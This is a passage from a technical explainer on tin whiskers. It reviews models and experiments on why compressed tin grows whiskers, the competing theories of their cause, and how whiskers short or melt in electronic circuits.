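- σ is the compressive stress in the tin away from the whisker.
- ℓ is a length that differs between the two models; Hutchinson and colleagues use the thickness of the tin layer.
- D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how readily tin atoms move through the layer.
- Ω is the volume of one mole of tin, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ cubic metres.
- R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature.
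- a is the radius of the whisker, and b is half the distance to the next whisker.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The model treats the whisker as a cylinder of radius a, supplied with tin from a surrounding disc of radius b. Stress falls from σ at the rim of the disc to zero at the whisker's root, and tin atoms move down this gradient. They enter through the sides of the root, whose area is proportional to a, but the whisker's cross-section is proportional to a², so thin whiskers lengthen faster than thick ones. Halving a whisker's thickness makes it grow somewhat less than four times as fast.

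Atoms move mainly along the grain boundaries, which occupy a tiny part of the layer. Hutchinson and colleagues allow for this by setting D to 2λD_gb/g, where D_gb is the diffusion coefficient within a boundary, λ is the boundary's effective thickness and g is the grain size. Boettinger and colleagues take λD_gb as 6 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second and g as 3 µm, which makes D equal to 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ square metres per second.

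For a whisker 2 µm thick on a 3 µm layer, with the nearest whiskers 200 µm away, at room temperature and under Lee and Lee's stress of 8 MPa, the equation gives a growth rate of about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second, or 0.9 mm a year. This is well within the range of published rates and close to the fastest growth on NASA's brass strips. Because D is so uncertain, the match shows only that ordinary diffusion along grain boundaries can supply tin at about the right rate. Simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, which also let the layer deform, produced growth rates in the observed range.

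Heating experiments at Brown support the same route. The researchers warmed tin on silicon, which expands much less, so the tin came under compression without any further reaction with copper. Between 45 and 65 °C, whisker growth sped up with temperature, with an activation energy of 0.37 electronvolts, close to that of diffusion along tin's grain boundaries. These results cover one kind of film and a 20-degree range, so they fall well short of the general values that the LETTERSS team considers missing.

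The equation predicts some growth at any compressive stress, however small, but in the same experiments, growth in the heated films stopped when the stress fell to about 15 MPa. This can't be a universal threshold, because Lee and Lee's tin grew whiskers at an average stress of about half that. The threshold probably depends on the grains in the particular layer.

### The grain that gives way first

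The stress acts on the whole layer, yet fewer than one grain in a thousand in the Brown samples became a whisker or hillock. The usual explanation is the shape of the grains. In most plated tin, they are columns that run from the bottom of the layer to the top, with vertical boundaries between them. An atom that squeezes into a vertical boundary pushes the columns sideways, which doesn't relieve a sideways pressure. Atoms could relieve it by escaping to the surface, but the oxide skin stops most of them. When researchers strip off the oxide, the stress falls rapidly.

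When a grain has a boundary running partly underneath it, atoms that settle in that boundary lift the grain. This can relieve the grain's stress, which keeps the pressure around its base lower than elsewhere, so atoms continue to move there.

Shallow grains at the surface have boundaries of this kind. *Effects of local film properties on the nucleation and growth*, a study from Purdue University, models how these grains grow. Atoms collect on the boundary beneath a grain, and the grain slides upwards past its neighbours. If its side boundaries stay where they are, it emerges with a constant thickness, as a whisker. If they move outwards as it rises, the grain absorbs its neighbours and becomes a hillock. The difference matters for electronics because a given volume of tin reaches much further as a whisker than as a hillock.

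The Brown group watched whiskers emerge in an electron microscope by imaging the same areas every ten minutes for two to six days. At one whisker site, nothing visible happened for 14 hours after plating. The oxide then cracked along the edge of a single grain, and within about 40 minutes the crack encircled it. Over the next 34 hours the grain grew to 14 µm long at a steady rate of about 3.6 mm a year, while staying about 1.1 µm thick. Other grains widened as they rose, and some tilted by 90 degrees or more.

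These observations left open whether whiskers simply emerge where the oxide is weak. To find out, the researchers used an ion beam to remove the oxide from circles 0.5 to 5 µm across, and kept the sample in a vacuum so that the oxide couldn't grow back. Nothing grew out of the holes they examined, although a hillock formed about 10 µm from one of them. A hole in the oxide was not enough, so the grain beneath evidently matters. The microscope shows only the surface, so they couldn't tell whether a suitable grain was there from the start or formed later.

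### Pressing on tin

Stress from a chemical reaction is hard to control, so several researchers have pressed on the tin instead. The first dramatic result came in 1954, when Fisher, Darken and Carroll clamped tin at 52 MPa and whiskers grew by about a micrometre a second. Cheng and colleagues note that atoms could not have moved that fast through the inside of the crystals. Fisher and colleagues proposed that the atoms had migrated from the highly stressed tin to the bases of the whiskers, and this idea is still the core of the accepted explanation.

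Their growth rate, however, is hard to explain. With the values used above, the equation predicts only about 6 mm a year at 52 MPa, which is roughly 5,000 times too slow. Cheng and colleagues have suggested that tin can flow somewhat like a liquid along its boundary with the underlying metal, which would be much faster than ordinary diffusion.

A modern version of the experiment produced far slower growth. Jagtap, Jain and Chason (2020), in *Whisker growth under a controlled driving force*, built a clamp small enough to fit inside an electron microscope. Springs kept the pressure constant at 25 MPa, and the tin sat on tungsten with only 40 nanometres of copper between them, so the reaction with copper contributed little. Whiskers near the clamp grew by 0.5 to 1.5 µm a day. Fisher and colleagues had seen whiskers grow about that much in a second, at only twice the pressure.

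Jagtap and colleagues suggest that experiments disagree partly because some did not hold the stress constant and some used metals that react with tin. Neither seems likely to explain a more than 50,000-fold difference. The slow result is much closer to what people see on real components, so the 1954 figure seems a poor guide to how whiskers normally grow.

The new clamp also let the researchers follow the stress as it spread. The first growths appeared beside the pressed area, and later ones appeared up to 200 µm away. Over two weeks, only about a quarter became long whiskers, all within 30 µm of the clamp. Those further out generally started later and grew more slowly. Many whiskers stopped growing while the clamp was still on, and the researchers could not determine why.

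The 2022 experiment by Jagtap and colleagues is the most direct evidence that stress drives whisker growth. They plated 2.5 µm of tin on glass and waited until the small amount of copper beneath it had finished reacting. By then the tin was in slight tension and had no whiskers. They then pressed on about 3 square millimetres of the tin at 28 MPa for 48 hours, removed the load for 24 hours and put it back.

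Whiskers grew steadily under the load, stopped when the researchers removed it and started again when they restored it. The team followed 26 of them. Within 10 µm of the clamp, their average growth fell from 3.2 cubic micrometres an hour before the interruption to 1.14 afterwards. Part of the drop came from whiskers that stopped for good after the load returned. Twelve new whiskers also appeared.

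Supporters of the rival explanations have not done the equivalent experiment, turning growth on and off by controlling an electric field or corrosion while holding stress constant. The stress experiment doesn't show which source of stress matters most on an ordinary component, but it makes it hard to argue that stress is incidental.

### What lead changes

Lead could suppress whiskers by stopping the reaction with copper, by reducing the stress in some other way, or by giving the stress a harmless outlet. The NIST experiment on bronze strips helps to separate these possibilities, because Boettinger and colleagues plated pure tin, tin with copper and tin with lead under nearly identical conditions. This is how the 16 µm layers compared:

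| | Pure tin | Tin with about 3% copper | Tin with about 2% lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressive stress soon after plating | 15.5 MPa | 36.5 MPa | 4.0 MPa |
| Shape of the grains | Columns | Columns | Similar width and height |
| Growths on the surface | Conical hillocks, about 20 µm | Whiskers of about 200 µm and hillocks of about 50 µm | None after 85 days |

Lead did not stop the reaction. About a year after plating, all three layers had 1.5 to 2.5 µm of intermetallic where they met the bronze. So the tin-lead had the same persistent source of stress as the pure tin.

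It did start with less stress. Freshly plated tin can hold more copper or lead in its crystals than is stable, and the excess soon separates out as fine particles. Boettinger and colleagues calculated that the layer shrinks by about 0.13% when lead separates and swells by about 2.2% when copper separates and forms intermetallic particles inside the grains. Those changes are in the right direction to explain the stresses in the table, but the predicted sizes don't match well, especially for copper, where the calculated effect is about twenty times too large.

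The more important difference is probably the shape of the grains. Lead breaks up the columns and leaves equiaxed grains, which are roughly as wide as they are tall. Such a layer has many horizontal and slanting boundaries at all depths, so atoms under pressure can settle on a nearby boundary and lift the tin above it slightly, instead of travelling to a rare surface grain. The whole layer thickens by a tiny amount, and no single grain rises far above the rest.

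The NIST measurements of creep fit this explanation. Under the same stress, tin-lead changed shape fastest, followed by pure tin and then tin-copper. But hardness tests gave tin-lead and pure tin the same estimated strength, 44 MPa. This suggests that tin-lead relieves stress faster because of how its grains are arranged, not because lead makes the metal softer.

Jadhav and colleagues point out an apparent paradox. A few grains that give way easily cause whiskers, but a layer made up mostly of such grains should be safe, because stress can be relieved throughout the layer. Tin-lead seems to form such a layer.

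Not every added metal helps, and copper encourages whiskers. In tin-copper, intermetallic particles sit on the grain boundaries and pin them in place. A rising grain then can't spread sideways, so its tin goes into a whisker or a large, contorted hillock. In the pure tin, the boundaries could move, and low, electrically harmless cones formed instead. Traces of copper in the plating bath may explain why some commercial tin grows whiskers, since the NIST group had earlier found whiskers on its bright tin only when it added copper to a very pure bath.

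Grain shape can't be the whole explanation. Boettinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which whiskers grew from tin and tin-copper finishes whose grains were not columns. When they re-examined their own strips after two and a half years, they found a few whiskers about 20 µm long on the thinnest tin-lead layer, which was 3 µm thick. They suspected that handling had bent the strips. If so, the whiskers are consistent with the stress explanation, because bending can add stress faster than even tin-lead relieves it.

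Researchers at NIST have since tried to reproduce lead's effect with bismuth. They plated the tin in pulses to enrich its surface with bismuth, much as lead enriches it naturally during plating. The enrichment broke up the columns into equiaxed grains. The researchers expect such a layer to creep evenly and relieve its stress quickly, without forming whiskers or hillocks.

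## What about whisker growth is still not understood?

Researchers can explain in general why compressed tin grows whiskers, but they can't examine a new tin finish and predict which grains will become whiskers, when each whisker will start growing, or how long it will get. They also can't explain why one sample grows hundreds of whiskers while an apparently identical one grows none.

Theorists have usually had the more modest aim of explaining whisker growth in general. *Theory of Tin Whisker Growth*, a workshop presentation by Smetana (2005), lists criteria credited to Fisher. A mechanism has to produce a single crystal and account for steady growth, the incubation time, and sudden stops after fast growth. A theory could meet all these criteria without predicting anything about a particular component.

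Some early theories failed for simpler reasons. In the 1950s several physicists blamed dislocations, which are lines in a crystal where the rows of atoms are misaligned. In some of these theories, whiskers grew at the tip, which Koonce and Arnold's observations ruled out. In others, the dislocations were at the base. But according to Smetana, a 1958 X-ray study found no sign of the screw dislocations that some of them required, and other researchers found whiskers pointing in directions that dislocations don't normally slip in.

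The differences between similar samples are harder to explain. *Microscopic structure of metal whiskers* (Borra, Georgiev and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of one whisker for every 1,000 to 100,000 grains, and notes that some nominally identical samples have many whiskers and others none. Panashchenko kept one batch of tin-plated copper on a shelf for five years and it grew no whiskers, while another batch had about 22 per square millimetre after 20 days.

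### Lengths and thicknesses

Whisker sizes follow a pattern, though not one that helps much with prediction. Panashchenko measured two large sets of whiskers and found that both lengths and thicknesses fitted lognormal distributions. The last row of this table extends the fitted curves to whiskers longer than 1 mm:

| | Tin on copper, after temperature cycling and damp heat | Tin on brass, after 11 years in an office |
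|---|---|---|
| Whiskers measured | 877 | 187 |
| Median thickness | 4.4 µm | 3.2 µm |
| Median length | 13 µm | 150 µm |
| Share longer than 1 mm | About 3 in 10 billion | About 1 in 20 |

The median lengths differ by a factor of 11, but the shares of dangerous whiskers differ by a factor of more than 100 million. The smaller share is not a reliable estimate, because it lies far outside the range of the data, but the comparison shows that a modest error in the fitted curve causes an enormous error in the estimated number of long whiskers.

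The length of the longest whisker also depends on how many whiskers there are. On the brass sample, the curve implies that about one whisker in 100 is longer than 2 mm and one in 10,000 is longer than 1 cm. The longest whisker is therefore likely to be longer on a large plated surface than on a small one with the same finish.

Panashchenko also checked whether thin whiskers grow longer, as they would if every whisker received the same volume of tin, but found little correlation between length and thickness (−0.06 in one set and −0.14 in the other). This is hard to reconcile with the growth-rate equation in the previous section, in which thin whiskers lengthen faster than thick ones. The equation may still be right for a whisker that is growing steadily. If so, differences in when whiskers start and stop growing must be large enough to hide the effect.

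Whiskers can stop growing and later restart. In *The stochastic growth of metal whiskers*, Subedi, Niraula and Karpov (2017) collected published cases of whiskers that paused for days or years. In their theory, the probability of a pause is inversely proportional to its duration, so a pause of 10 to 100 days is as likely as one of 1 to 10 days. They also expect longer whiskers to pause for longer. They haven't yet tested the formula against a large set of measured pauses, but the cases they collected show that a whisker that hasn't grown for months may start growing again.

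A lognormal shape tends to appear whenever many random influences multiply together. Most of the mechanisms proposed below could involve such influences, so the shape doesn't identify which mechanism is at work.

### Cracks in the oxide

In 1994 K. N. Tu proposed that whiskers depend on the tin's oxide skin, which keeps stress in the tin until the skin cracks at a weak spot and lets tin out. Tu and colleagues later suggested that a very thick skin would block whiskers. Researchers also thought that tin without oxide was unlikely to grow whiskers, but they based this on an experiment with aluminium.

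The best support comes from *An Investigation into the Effect of a Post-electroplating Electrochemical Oxidation Treatment*, in which Ashworth, Haspel and colleagues thickened the oxide on fresh plating by passing a current through it in a mild solution. This method avoids the side effects of heating. On tin-copper plated over copper, untreated samples had 221 whiskers per square centimetre after 60 days, while samples treated in two different solutions had 22 and 27. After 180 days, the untreated samples had 1,432 and the treated ones had 128 and 198. On samples with even thicker oxide, the remaining whiskers often grew from patches that had oxidised less, as Tu's theory would predict.

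Ashworth and colleagues concede that a thick oxide may only delay whiskers, since stress will eventually build up enough to crack it. If so, the delay is long. After 180 days, the treated samples still had fewer whiskers than the untreated ones had after 60 days.

The same treatment worked even better on tin-plated brass, which grew no whiskers in 270 days. But the oxide seems to have helped there for a different reason, by stopping zinc in the brass from reaching the tin's surface and forming zinc oxide. When the researchers stripped the thick oxide from a small area, zinc collected there and whiskers grew within about 90 days. The brass result is therefore poor evidence for Tu's mechanism.

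### Why the vacuum experiments conflict

Ashworth and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether whiskers need an oxide at all. Researchers removed the oxide from a tin-copper film with an ion beam and stored the film in vacuum for nine days. New whiskers still grew, and the researchers could identify them by their lack of a shadow, because features already present during the cleaning had left visible shadows on the surface.

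The Brown University group's results suggest the opposite, since removing the oxide relieved the stress and nothing grew out of the small holes they cut in it. But if the grains were 1 to 3 µm wide, even the largest holes exposed a couple of dozen grains at most. With at most one whisker per 1,000 grains, the group would probably have seen nothing even if the oxide made no difference.

The stress results are harder to dismiss, but each group may be right about its own film. Tin-copper has pinned grain boundaries and a higher starting stress, so it could plausibly stay under stress without an oxide, whereas pure tin might not. To check this, someone would have to strip the oxide from both metals in the same chamber and measure the stress as whiskers appear.

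Other vacuum experiments left the original oxide in place. The vacuum kept the oxide from thickening and its cracks from healing, but these experiments did not test tin without an oxide. Suganuma and colleagues repeatedly heated and cooled tin, and Ashworth and colleagues report that whiskers grew less in air than in vacuum, possibly because the oxide thickened in air. *Thermal stress driven Sn whisker growth* (2013) describes whiskers in both environments over up to 1,000 cycles, with a density and size that depended on the thickness of the plating. Each cycle renews the stress, so an oxide was less necessary to preserve it. These results don't contradict Arnold's report of whiskers in vacuum, since tin plated in air already has an oxide when it goes into the chamber.

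### Stress or its gradient

The usual explanation is that a whisker grows because the tin layer as a whole is under compression. In 2009 M. Sobiech and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Metals Research argued that the cause is a strain gradient, meaning that the stretching or squeezing produced by stress varies from place to place. They examined growing whiskers with X-rays at Argonne National Laboratory. *How tin whiskers grow* (Physics Today, 2009) explains that the intermetallic had grown up along the grain boundaries and was most developed directly beneath a whisker's root. The team proposed that the intermetallic squeezes the bottom of a 3 µm tin layer and leaves the top slightly stretched, and that atoms then move up the layer and along it to the whisker.

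Physics Today was premature in announcing that the mechanism had "only now been elucidated," but the proposed mechanism does address a real difficulty. Jagtap, Sethuraman and Kumar (2020), in *Critical Evaluation of Relative Importance of Stress and Stress Gradient*, list results that don't fit a simple link between compression and whiskers. A tin-manganese coating grew whiskers within hours while in tension the whole time. Tin baked at 150 °C for an hour went into compression after about 150 days but still grew none. Among researchers who applied external stress, some found more whiskers under compression and others under tension.

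Jagtap, Sethuraman and Kumar of the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore plated 4 µm of tin on brass and measured its stress in two ways. The bending of the brass gave the average stress through the tin, which settled at a compression of about 12 MPa after 400 hours. X-ray measurements gave the stress in the top 0.7 µm, which was compressive at first and became steadily less so. After about 420 hours the surface was less compressed than the tin beneath it, a difference that should drive atoms upwards.

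However, whiskers had first appeared after about 180 hours, when the average gradient still pointed the wrong way. The researchers suggest that cracks in the oxide had already created small stress-free spots. That is reasonable, but it means that the gradient they measured did not start the first whiskers and at most helped later growth. Their explanation for the first whiskers depends on cracks in the oxide, as Tu's does.

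They then bent plated brass strips so that the tin was either stretched on the outside of the curve or squeezed on the inside. After seven days at 50 °C, the stretched tin had more and longer whiskers. The number of whiskers rose with tension and fell slightly with compression. They concluded that the stress gradient matters more than the sign or size of the stress.

The bending test is good evidence that applied tension doesn't prevent whiskers, but much weaker evidence that the gradient causes them. Bending changes the stress and the gradient together, so the number of whiskers would rise with both, whichever was the cause. The imposed gradient was also small. The strip was 200 µm thick, and if the tin was again about 4 µm thick, its outer surface stretched only about 4% more than its base.

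The stretched side also had more intermetallic, which covered 65% of the area under the tin compared with 43% on the squeezed side. So the tin that was supposed to be in tension also had a stronger source of compression. Tin creeps quickly at 50 °C, so much of the applied tension may have faded during the week. The model used to calculate the stresses left out creep, so its results would not include this loss.

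The Brown experiment in which whiskers stopped and restarted with the load doesn't settle the matter either, because pressing on a small area created both compression and a gradient between the pressed tin and its surroundings, and releasing the clamp reduced both. Both sides' explanations require some kind of gradient, since atoms won't flow to a whisker unless the pressure there is lower. The two sides disagree about whether the layer as a whole has to be under compression or whether local differences are enough.

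### Why one grain and not another

Neither stress nor its gradient explains why a particular grain grows. Smetana, who worked for the telecommunications company Alcatel, proposed that the slope of the grain's boundaries does. Smetana calculated that the stress on a boundary at 45 degrees is about 30% lower than on a vertical one, because the force acts over an area about 1.4 times as large. The pressure directly across the sloped boundary is lower still, at half that on a vertical one, because part of the force acts along the slope. Atoms move to the sloped boundary from the vertical ones nearby, and the grain slides upwards along the slope, which opens gaps at its base for more atoms. If the grain slides on one side only, new material collects there and the whisker curves.

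The main evidence for the theory comes from microscopy. Smetana reports that every whisker grain he and his colleagues had seen in cross-section had sloping boundaries at its base. The theory also fits the grain structure of tin-lead, but it doesn't predict how many whiskers will grow or how long they will get. It also has trouble explaining the non-columnar finishes that Boettinger and colleagues mention, which grew whiskers too. And cross-sections of whiskers can't show how many grains with the same slope never grew one.

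Smetana thought the sloping boundaries usually form after plating, through recrystallisation, in which new grains replace old ones in a strained metal. He admitted that the boundaries don't prove this, since the grain could have had that shape from the start. P. Vianco and J. Rejent based their theory on dynamic recrystallisation, in which new grains form while the metal is still deforming. In their theory, slow creep stores energy in the tin until a new grain forms and grows outwards as a whisker. Incubation is then the time needed to store enough energy, and a film that creeps in a different way might never grow whiskers.

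Wang (2021), in *Modeling and Experimental Behavior Studies on Tin Whiskers*, built a computer model based on this theory and also deposited tin through fine grids to form small patches. The patches grew over 86% fewer whiskers than continuous films, and below a certain volume of tin, none grew. A minimum volume would make sense if a new grain has to draw on the strained metal around it. But the gaps between the patches could also have relieved the stress, as Wang acknowledges, and most of the rival theories would then predict the same result. Direct proof would require images of the same spot, including the part below the surface, before and after the new grain formed.

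### Electric fields

Karpov (2014), in *Electrostatic theory of metal whiskers*, proposed a quite different driving force. A metal surface has patches of positive and negative charge, caused by contamination, oxide, grain boundaries or local stress, and these create strong electric fields just above it. A metal needle in such a field becomes polarised, with opposite charges at its two ends, and this lowers the energy of the system. The change in energy when a whisker forms is

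$$F = -\frac{\varepsilon E^{2} h^{3}}{3\Lambda} + \pi\, d\, h\, \gamma$$

Here h is the whisker's length, d its thickness, E the field, ε the permittivity of the surroundings (about 1 in air, in Karpov's units), γ the energy needed to create each unit area of new surface, and Λ a number that depends weakly on the whisker's shape. The first term is the electrical energy released as the whisker grows, and the second is the energy needed to create the new surface. For a very short whisker the second term is larger, so random thermal motion has to carry the whisker over an energy barrier. Past a critical length, growth releases energy. With a field of a million volts per centimetre, Karpov puts the critical length at about 10 nanometres and the barrier at 1 to 10 electronvolts.

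The theory is meant to explain more than most of its rivals. It predicts an incubation time of roughly 8 to 28 hours. In this account, whiskers vary in length because each stops growing where it happens to reach a region of weak field. The resulting distribution is close to lognormal, although Karpov chose the patch size and another constant to make it fit. The basic version predicts growth about a hundred times too fast, and a more careful calculation reduces this error at least tenfold. Karpov calls the work a "sketch of theory in its infancy" and lists kinks and the role of crystal structure among the things it doesn't explain.

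The energy barrier seems to be the weakest point of Karpov's theory. It is a few electronvolts only if the surface tension γ is about 30 ergs per square centimetre, the lowest value Karpov considers. With the ordinary value for tin, about 500, the same formula gives roughly 250 electronvolts, which thermal motion at room temperature would never overcome. Even if the barrier is low, a small change in it greatly changes how long a whisker takes to cross it. With the shortest time constant in the paper, crossing a barrier of 1 electronvolt would take about two hours, and crossing one of 1.3 would take about 22 years. If the theory is right, predicting when a real finish will grow whiskers would require very precise measurements of its surface.

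The theory also has difficulty explaining thickness, since it starts with needles about a nanometre thick and real whiskers are a thousand times thicker. Borra and colleagues, including Karpov, suggest that many thin filaments grow side by side and merge. They cut a thin slice from a whisker and saw lines running along it, with a spacing similar to the grain size of the film, about 67 nanometres. But they imaged only one whisker this way, and they note that the thinning may have caused some of the fine texture.

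The most striking experiment supporting the theory used a hospital radiotherapy machine. In *Evidence of rapid tin whisker growth under electron irradiation*, Vasko, Warrell and colleagues (2018) exposed tin films 0.15 µm thick, usually considered too thin to grow whiskers, to an electron beam for a total of 20 hours. The beam charged the glass beneath the tin, which created an electric field at the tin's surface. The irradiated tin grew about 335 whiskers per square millimetre, averaging 5 µm in length, while the untreated samples grew none.

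The beam evidently produced whiskers, but the electric field may not have been the cause. Vasko and colleagues report no measurements of the film's stress or temperature during the test, and the ionised air around the sample might have altered its oxide. They estimate the field from the strength at which air breaks down, about 30,000 volts per centimetre. That is about a thirtieth of the field that Karpov assumes is already there, so it isn't clear why adding it would make such a difference. The growth rate, about 2 mm a year, is fast but within the published range for ordinary whiskers. In some earlier tests with an applied voltage, whiskers grew faster, but those tests used large currents, which can move atoms by themselves. Another test showed no effect, and one produced fewer whiskers.

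### Whiskers from loose tin atoms

Some of the newest work starts with Ti2SnC instead of plated tin. This ceramic has layers of tin atoms between layers of titanium carbide, and whiskers grow on it quickly and in large numbers. In *Atomized Tin-induced Bimetallic Whisker Growth*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ground Ti2SnC until it broke down and released what they call atomised tin. They embedded the product in tin, bismuth and lead and kept the samples at 60 °C for three days. Whiskers grew from all three metals. Some contained both tin and bismuth, and the lead samples produced whiskers of tin and lead.

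Xia and colleagues conclude that a supply of loose tin atoms is critical. They think these atoms release heat as they crystallise, briefly melting tiny pools of tin and bismuth so material can flow to the whisker. That would be a new mechanism, but heat escapes from such a small region almost instantly, and tin crystallising inside another metal could also put that metal under pressure. Plated tin with a few per cent of lead is a very different material from lead with tin forced into it, so the whiskers on lead don't contradict lead's record of suppressing whiskers in tin finishes.

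Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of whisker growth by crafting more decomposition-resistant Ti2SnC MAX phase*, added vanadium to the ceramic. This made the ceramic decompose less and stopped the whiskers. They offer both a chemical and an electrostatic explanation, so the result doesn't distinguish between those theories. Xia, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *In situ growth of Sn nanowires on an Al matrix*, grew tin wires on aluminium on purpose and attribute their growth to heat-driven diffusion of atoms. This work shows that tin can form whiskers without plating or a copper layer underneath. It is unknown whether ordinary plated tin contains anything like atomised tin.

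### What would settle it

*Stress-driven whisker formation in lithium metal batteries* (2025) describes a consensus among tin researchers that whiskers need compression along the tin layer, a route for atoms to reach the whisker, and a surface layer that limits other ways of relieving the stress. The evidence is strongest for the route, because the isotope experiment showed directly that tin travels to whiskers from a distance. Most researchers also accept the other two conditions, but the coatings that grew whiskers in tension cast doubt on the need for compression, and the oxide-free whiskers in vacuum cast doubt on the need for a surface layer. Whiskers can grow without intermetallic between the tin and the metal below. In *Examination of Sn Electrodeposit on a Substrate Not Forming Intermetallic* (2008), Williams, Moon and colleagues grew them from tin-copper on tungsten, where no intermetallic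 forms.

The proposals are not all mutually exclusive. A crack in the oxide could create the gradient that feeds a sloping grain, and Karpov allows that stress may produce the charged patches. To separate them, researchers would have to change one condition at a time on matching films while measuring the stress in each. Some results would count heavily against a proposal:

| Proposal | Result that would count against it |
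|---|---|
| Cracked oxide | Pure tin without oxide grows as many whiskers as tin with it |
| Strain gradient | Reversing the gradient, with the same average stress, makes no difference |
| Dynamic recrystallisation | Whiskers grow from grains that have been there since plating |
| Sloping boundaries | Grains with only vertical boundaries grow whiskers just as often |
| Electric fields | A strong field, with no current or radiation, has no effect at constant stress |

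The electrical test is probably the easiest. Karpov suggested placing the tin between two flat plates and applying a voltage, which avoids the complications of an electron beam.

The most informative experiment would be to map every grain in a fresh film in three dimensions, including its boundaries below the surface, and then wait to see which ones grow. It would test recrystallisation and sloping boundaries together, and it is the only one of these experiments that addresses why a particular grain becomes a whisker. It would be difficult because researchers would have to map so many grains. If one grain in 1,000 becomes a whisker, they would need to map 100,000 grains to catch 100 whiskers, which is about a square millimetre of film if the grains are 3 µm across. If the rate is one in 100,000, they would need ten million grains and an area about the size of a fingernail. The map would also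 have to be fine enough to show the slope of each boundary, and researchers would have to make it without cutting into the tin.

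## How does a whisker damage a circuit?

A tin whisker can short two conductors for as long as it stays in place, or only until the current melts it. It can also start a metal vapour arc, a discharge through vaporised metal that carries far more current than the whisker could, or break off and cause trouble elsewhere. The outcome depends mainly on how much voltage and current the circuit can supply, and partly on whether air surrounds the whisker.

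Brief shorts are probably the most common whisker failure. Pecht and colleagues quote an aerospace standards group's view that the vast majority of reported whisker failures were intermittent shorts, caused by a whisker that had grown to a neighbouring conductor. The true share is unknown because a whisker that melts leaves little evidence.

### Loose whiskers

Whiskers bend easily and can snap off when equipment vibrates. *Tin Whisker Electrical Short Circuit Characteristics—Part I* (Courey, Asfour and colleagues, 2008) compares their movement under a microscope to grass in the wind. A loose whisker can land across conductors far from where it grew, even ones without a tin finish. It can also spoil an optical surface or jam a microscopic mechanical device. NASA's *Tin Whisker (and Other Metal Whisker) Homepage* lists field failures caused by whiskers that broke loose from the lids of radio-frequency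 parts.

### Why touching is not enough

A thin film of tin oxide covers a whisker and acts almost as an insulator, so a whisker that touches a conductor doesn't necessarily cause a short. Han (2012), in *Assessment of an Electrical Shorting and Metal Vapor Arcing Potential*, measured films 3.75 and 6.45 nanometres thick on two whiskers. Significant current flows only when the voltage is high enough to break through the film, or when something scrapes or presses through it.

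Courey and colleagues measured this breakdown voltage on whiskers from tin-plated rails that hold circuit boards in the Space Shuttle's flight control electronics. They lightly touched a fine probe to the side of a whisker, then raised the voltage from 0 to 45 V in steps of 0.1 V. A 10-kilohm resistor limited the current to avoid destroying the whisker. At breakdown, the current jumped from nanoamperes to milliamperes (mA).

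*Tin Whisker Electrical Short Circuit Characteristics—Part II* (Courey, Asfour and colleagues, 2009) describes tests of 35 whiskers and then 200 more. In the larger test, the median breakdown voltage, at which a whisker begins to conduct, was 5.9 V and the mean was 8.0 V. Two whiskers still hadn't conducted at 45 V. The curve fitted to these results implies that about 40% of whiskers would conduct at 5 V and about 98% at 28 V, the supply voltage of the Shuttle's electronics.

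Han's results for another 200 whiskers were similar, with a median of 5.3 V for a gold-plated probe and 4.8 V for a tin-plated one. The difference between the probes was not statistically significant. Courey and colleagues had found a much higher median, 11.9 V, in their first test, and thought the voltage was lower in their second partly because they had switched to a gold-plated probe, which has no oxide of its own. Han's results cast some doubt on that explanation.

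How hard the whisker presses on the conductor seems to matter more. In a separate test, Han found that breakdown took less than 1 V once the force exceeded about 1.5 micronewtons. A loose whisker 2 µm thick and 4 mm long weighs less than a thousandth of that force, and the voltage has to break down the oxide at two contacts instead of one. The probe tests therefore probably overstate how readily loose whiskers cause shorts.

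A whisker that grows into its neighbour and buckles presses harder, so Han expects it to conduct at less than 1 V. That is plausible for short, thick whiskers, but many long ones may still need several volts, because Han's buckling formula gives a force of only about 0.6 micronewtons for a whisker 1 mm long and 2 µm thick.

Voltage can also pull a whisker into contact with a conductor it wasn't touching. Han placed a probe 294 µm from a whisker and raised the voltage. At 25 V the whisker bent, touched the probe and conducted, and it sprang back when Han switched the voltage off. An inspector who finds a gap between a whisker and the next conductor therefore can't be sure that the two never touched.

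### When the whisker melts

Once current flows, it heats the whisker. In a vacuum, nearly all of this heat has to leave through the ends, so the middle gets hottest. Han credits Henning Leidecker of NASA with working out the current at which the middle melts. The full formula is

$$I = \frac{2\sqrt{L}\,T_0}{R_0}\,\arccos\!\left(\frac{T_0}{T_f}\right)$$

Here R₀ is the whisker's resistance when cold, T₀ is the temperature of its ends and T_f is its melting point, both in kelvin. L is the Lorenz number, about 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ volts squared per kelvin squared. It links how well a metal conducts heat to how well it conducts electricity, since electrons carry most of the heat and the current.

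The formula follows if electrical resistance also rises in proportion to absolute temperature, which is roughly true of tin. The temperature along the whisker then follows a cosine curve that peaks in the middle, and the whisker melts when the peak reaches T_f. For tin at room temperature, the formula reduces to 87.5 millivolts divided by R₀.

A whisker 1 mm long and 2 µm thick has a resistance of about 36 ohms, so it should melt at about 2.4 mA. Suppose it connects a 5-volt signal line to ground and its oxide has broken down. If the line gets its voltage through a 10-kilohm resistor, no more than 0.5 mA can flow, so the whisker survives as a lasting short that holds the line at almost zero volts. A supply with a resistance of 1 ohm would drive more than 100 mA through the whisker and melt it, perhaps causing only a momentary glitch. At 5 volts, this whisker should melt only if the supply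 resistance is below about 2 kilohms.

Whiskers survive larger currents in air than in a vacuum. Han melted 19 of them at atmospheric pressure, which took between 10 and 60 mA, at least twice what the vacuum formula predicts. One with a resistance of 32 ohms lasted until 14.6 mA, although the formula predicts 2.7 mA. Thicker whiskers carried more current, but length made no clear difference, as would be expected if much of the heat escapes through the sides. Han also found that the oxide, which melts at a far higher temperature than tin, can hold the molten metal together like a tube. In a circuit that supplies 5 mA, a whisker could therefore cause a lasting short on the ground but only a brief one in space.

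### Thin whiskers in air and vacuum

In *Electrical characterization of thermal vacuum grown submicron-thick Sn whiskers* (2025), Skwarek, Illés and colleagues studied much thinner whiskers for the European Space Agency. They evaporated a layer of tin 400 to 500 nanometres thick onto copper and kept the sample in a vacuum at 50 °C for 1,000 hours. Most whiskers were a little over 1 µm long, but the longest reached 139 µm. Some were thin, straight needles, and others were thicker, twisted "nodule-type" whiskers.

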